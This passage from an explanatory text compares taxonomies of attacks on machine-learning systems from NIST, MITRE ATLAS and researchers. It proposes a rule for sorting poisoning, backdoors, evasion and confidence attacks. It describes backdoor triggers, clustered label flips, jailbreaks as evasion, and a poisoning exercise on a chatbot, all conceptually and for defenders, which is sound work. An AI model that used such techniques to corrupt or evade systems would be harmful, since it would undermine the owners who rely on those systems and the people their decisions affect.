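Earlier authors treated an attack's consequences as part of the attacker's intent. Tabassi and colleagues separated the two because the consequences also depend on the defences and may not be what the attacker wanted. In the example of the spam filter with a human reviewer, suppose a spammer changes each feature of the message at (1.5, 0.5) by 0.7, hoping to reach the inbox. The score falls from 2.5 to 0.4 and p from 0.924 to 0.60. The attack reduces the filter's confidence but doesn't achieve the evasion the spammer intended,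 because the message goes to the reviewer.

This taxonomy lists confidence reduction first among integrity violations, followed by the three kinds of misclassification that Papernot had helped to define a few years earlier. Tabassi and colleagues add that an availability violation may also involve reduced confidence, if the reduction makes the model's output unusable. The same drop in confidence can therefore count as either kind of violation, depending on how much harm it does.

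NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 and replaced it with the AI 100-2 series. According to Finadium's *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems*, the first guidelines came out in January 2024, and the later revision updated and restructured the part on generative AI. The latest edition, from March 2025, is *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues.

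Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by five properties: the type of system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The type of system is either predictive, such as a spam filter, or generative, such as a chatbot. For predictive systems, they list six capabilities:

- control of training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of test data
- control of the source code
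- the ability to send queries
- a "label limit", which is really a restriction, since it means that the attacker can't choose the labels of poisoned examples

They then connect each goal to the capabilities an attacker needs to achieve it. They describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

Their index gives each class of attack a number, and many classes appear under more than one goal. Clean-label poisoning appears under both availability and integrity. For generative systems, prompt injection appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. A defender who identifies the method may therefore not know the attacker's goal. Confidence reduction had an entry in 2019 but has none in the 2025 index. On its web page for the 2025 edition, NIST warns of an error on the page that contains most of this index and promises a correction.

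Vassilev and colleagues set out to standardise the terms, but some of their examples don't fit their headings. They call Kearns and Li's 1988 work an early instance of evasion, although it is about corrupted training examples. Under availability poisoning, they also list an attack on detectors that protect industrial equipment. The attacker imitates faulty sensors during retraining so that the detector later misses a real attack, which is closer to an integrity violation by their own definitions.

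MITRE also maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a public catalogue for security teams. It follows the model of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions, and arranges techniques by the step of an attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage. An investigator who has found one step can therefore look up what might come before or after it. Vassilev and colleagues mention several ATLAS case studies in which researchers evaded commercial products, including malware detectors from Cylance and Palo Alto Networks, and note that these demonstrations didn't lead to attacks by criminals.

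The table matches the three kinds of attack to the terms in each scheme. Confidence attacks have two columns because an attacker can carry them out through training or inputs.

| Scheme | Quality attack | Confidence attack through training | Confidence attack through inputs | Evasion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, 2018 | Poisoning, mainly under integrity | Poisoning, under integrity or availability | Reduced confidence, under integrity or availability | Integrity attack at inference |
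| Biggio and Roli | Poisoning for availability | Poisoning for integrity, if it prepares a later intrusion | No cell | Evasion |
| Tabassi and colleagues | Poisoning, with an availability violation | Poisoning, with an integrity violation | Confidence reduction, an integrity violation | Evasion, with misclassification |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Data poisoning, under availability | Targeted or backdoor poisoning, under integrity | No class of its own | Evasion, under integrity |
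| MITRE ATLAS | Poisoning training data, eroding a model's integrity | Poisoning training data, planting a backdoor | Swamping a system with misleading data, if it wastes analysts' time | Evading a model |

The existing categories only approximately fit confidence attacks made through training. Kegelmeyer's clustered label flips resemble availability poisoning because they cause errors on many ordinary inputs, but they get past the owner's check in the way a backdoor does. None of these schemes uses what the owner measured as a criterion.

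The surveys disagree just as much about confidence reduction. Fazelnia and colleagues list it as a form of evasion, as does the white paper on certified systems, while Harbi and colleagues define it as tampering with training data. Tabassi and colleagues have the most consistent solution, which is to treat lower confidence as a consequence that either method can produce. But an owner who reads only "confidence reduction" in an incident report still has to find out whether to inspect the training data or the inputs.

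### What the three kinds leave out

Quality, confidence and evasion attacks all make a model's answers or scores worse. Some attackers don't need that.

An attacker can train a substitute on a model's outputs simply to have a copy. The original still works as well, but its owner loses the exclusive use of something expensive to build. Vassilev and colleagues classify this "model extraction" under privacy, alongside attacks on the training data. In *membership inference*, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, often by exploiting models' tendency to be more confident about examples they were trained on. Suppose a clinic's model typically gives its own patients' records a confidence of 0.99 and similar records from elsewhere 0.85. Someone who submits a neighbour's record and gets 0.99 has reason to think the neighbour attended the clinic. This isn't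 a confidence attack, because the attacker reads the confidence scores without changing them. Other attacks reconstruct the training data or reveal general facts about it, such as the share of patients with a certain disease.

An *energy-latency attack* uses inputs that take a model unusually long to process. Suppose an ordinary message takes 10 milliseconds and an attacker's message takes a full second. If 1% of messages come from the attacker, the average rises from 10 to 19.9 milliseconds, so the owner needs about twice as much computing power even if every answer is right. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an attack on availability that requires only the ability to send queries. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) also mentions "sloth attacks", which slow a model down by poisoning its training.

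For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues put misuse in a separate category. A person who uses a chatbot to plan a crime may get accurate answers, and the victim is usually neither the owner nor another user. Misuse involves an evasion attack only if the person had to trick the model into answering. Kegelmeyer's later list covers part of misuse under "apply", but the three original names don't cover it at all.

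### Five cases

The attacker's goal does not always determine the category. If it did, sabotage would always be a quality attack, fraud would always be evasion, and wearing out reviewers would always be a confidence attack. Kegelmeyer's definition of evasion comes close to classifying by goal, since it depends on the outcome the attacker wants, whatever the means. Five cases show how far the goal determines the category.

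In the first, a company wants customers to abandon a rival's shared spam filter, and this goal stays the same whichever attack it uses. If it controls accounts whose "report spam" clicks become training data, it can poison the filter until accuracy falls, which is a quality attack. If it groups the false reports so that they agree, the owner's cross-validation may miss the damage, which makes it a confidence attack. If it can only send mail, it can disguise its own messages, which is evasion, but it can't make the filter worse at judging everyone else's. It might instead try to slow the filter down, which falls outside the three kinds.

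A fraudster may want a single payment approved. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used fake driving licences and wigs to get past ID.me, a face recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment benefit fraud. ID.me had found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including some that used masks or faked video. All of these people altered the input to a finished system, so their attacks were evasion. A fraudster with a friend at the supplier could have pursued the same goal by having a trigger planted during training.

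A spammer can get a message past the spam filter by rewriting it, or by adding a nonsense word to which someone has given a large negative weight. In either case, the owner sees the same result, one unwanted message in the inbox. Training the filter on disguised spam defends against rewriting, but it won't necessarily remove the planted weight. Checking the supplier could reveal that weight but does nothing about rewriting.

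In the third case, someone wants to overwhelm the people who review doubtful inputs. The attacker could alter thousands of inputs to lower the model's confidence, or send thousands of unaltered inputs that really are ambiguous. Only the first is a confidence attack, although both give the reviewers the same amount of extra work. An attacker can also create work for reviewers while wanting something else. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a phishing detector that passed uncertain pages to security analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered to fool the detector. Whoever altered these pages presumably wanted the detector to accept them, but only made it uncertain. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion, which fits the likely intention, but by its result it was a confidence attack.

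In the fourth case, a supplier plants a trigger in a model. Others may not know the supplier's goal, and the supplier may not have chosen one. The supplier could use the trigger to get its own messages through, sell it, or keep it in reserve. The supplier's actions are still enough to classify the attack. Tampering with training is a confidence attack here because it made the model less reliable without changing the accuracy its owner checks. Each later use of the trigger is an evasion attack, possibly by a different person.

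The last case is model theft, in which an attacker copies a model. Here the attacker's goal does decide the classification, since someone who only wants a copy isn't trying to make any answer worse. But a copy can also help prepare an evasion attack, as when researchers copied Proofpoint's spam filter to design messages that would evade the original. The owner sees a long series of queries either way and can't tell from them whether an evasion attack will follow.

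### A sorting rule

An attack's category therefore depends on the goal, the attacker's access and the effect on the model. It helps to ask about these in a fixed order:

1. **Could the attacker succeed without making any answer or score worse?** If so, the attack is outside the three kinds. It may be theft of the model, inference about training data, an attack on running cost, or misuse.
2. **Did the attacker tamper with the training data, the training code or the model's parameters?** If not, go to question 4.
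3. **Did the accuracy that the owner checks fall?** If it fell, this is a quality attack. If it held but the model became less reliable, this is a confidence attack. If the errors are limited to one chosen input or to inputs with a trigger, also record it as targeted poisoning or a backdoor.
4. **Did an altered input change the model's answer?** If it did, this is an evasion attack. If only the score changed, this is a confidence attack.

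The questions apply separately to planting a backdoor and to each input that contains its trigger. For a jailbreak, "worse" in question 1 means contrary to what the developer wanted, so a jailbreak counts as evasion even if the model's answer is accurate.

The extra label in question 3 matters because a backdoor can survive the fresh test set that would expose clustered label flips. If a fraudster used clean-label poisoning to get one payment approved, that would also count as a "confidence attack", though the term describes little about the fraud. Kegelmeyer's wider definition of evasion describes the fraudster's purpose better, but the rule is more useful to an owner deciding where to look for the tampering.

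Question 3 also makes an attack's category depend on how the owner checks accuracy, as with unlearnable examples. This is awkward for a catalogue of methods, but it reflects a real difference in what owners would notice.

### What practitioners report

Grosse and colleagues compared the access that researchers assume attackers have with the access that companies actually give. In an anonymous 43-question survey, they asked 271 people who worked with AI in industry whether outsiders could reach the training data, the inputs, the model or its outputs. They then compared the answers with the access required for six attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, membership inference and attribute inference.

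All six were possible in at least some companies. But researchers often assumed that attackers could change an unrealistic share of the training data or send an unrealistic number of queries. Outsiders could generally either query a company's model and see its outputs, or do neither. Companies' data sets also often had fewer features than those used in research, which matters because Koh and colleagues found that poisoning did the most damage where features outnumbered examples. Grosse and colleagues point out that some attacks need little data or few queries, so their results don't mean that companies are safe.

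Grosse and colleagues recruited the respondents through personal contacts, social media and online communities for AI engineers, so they weren't a random sample. The questions about access concerned outsiders, so the survey shows only part of what an employee or a dishonest supplier could do.

Grosse and colleagues classify poisoning under availability, backdoors and evasion under integrity, and the other three attacks under confidentiality. They have no entry for confidence reduction, so their survey can't show how often companies encounter confidence attacks, even though they asked respondents whether they had encountered an attack and what it involved.

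*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller survey of 12 professionals in security and machine learning. Five of them said they had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. The eight who had worked with neural networks were asked which attack was most typical. Five chose poisoning of the training data, two chose altered inputs, and one chose reverse engineering of the model.

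In their own words, the professionals mostly used the general language of computer security and privacy. One worried about "indirect access to information of private nature", and another about someone reverse-engineering embedded devices. One said that feature extraction in a defensive system "could be evaded easily". When asked about standard security goals, they rated confidentiality and integrity above availability for the data that goes into a model. If that view is common, owners may be paying too little attention to quality attacks. But 12 people, recruited at a women's cybersecurity conference and from one university's alumni, can't show whether it is, and Kakkad and colleagues treat these results as exploratory.

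They also found that education in security was statistically associated with concern about attacks on machine learning, but found no such association for education in machine learning. This fits an earlier interview study by Bieringer and colleagues, in which practitioners confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. Someone who has never learned the distinction may record a poisoned training set as a "data breach" and a copied model as "hacking", and neither would then be counted as an attack on machine learning.

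In a second study, Kakkad and colleagues gave 15 students two short exercises. In one, the students sent misleading messages to a bakery's chatbot, which retrained on what users told it. They aimed to lower its confidence score and make it mistake one kind of cookie for another product. The exercise combines all the meanings that the surveys keep apart, because the students poisoned the training data, reduced a confidence score and caused a particular wrong answer. Under the sorting rule, the attack is tampering with training, and its name then depends on whether the bakery checks accuracy for each product.

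### Does a firm need a robust model?

Grosse and colleagues argue that both attackers and defenders weigh costs against benefits. A defence is worth buying only if it costs less than the losses it prevents, and for many firms a model hardened against attack would not save enough to justify its cost.

Suppose a company uses a model to check 100,000 invoices a year, and each mistake costs $5 to fix. In Eykholt and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The same loss would mean 10,000 extra mistakes, or $50,000 a year. If fraud costs the company $30,000 a year, adversarial training would lose it money even if it stopped all the fraud. Requiring a second person to approve large payments would probably cost less and would also stop some frauds that don't involve the model.

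Ordinary security measures can also remove the access an attack needs. For targeted poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues suggest measures such as access controls and records of where data came from. Two of the 12 professionals in Kakkad and colleagues' survey thought companies could avoid attacks by following basic security practices. About two-thirds thought security measures would affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or overall performance, so they may be reluctant to change the model itself.

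This argument is strongest for attacks on training, because a company can often keep strangers away from its data. It is weaker for evasion, since a service such as ID.me has to accept pictures from the public, and access controls cannot stop a man from submitting a photo of himself in a wig. The argument also depends on having time to correct mistakes. A company can hold a suspicious payment until someone checks it, but a driverless car that misreads a stop sign has to act within seconds. Papernot and colleagues therefore regard a secure model as necessary, though not sufficient, for a secure system. That seems right for the car, but the second signature can provide much of the same protection for the invoices.
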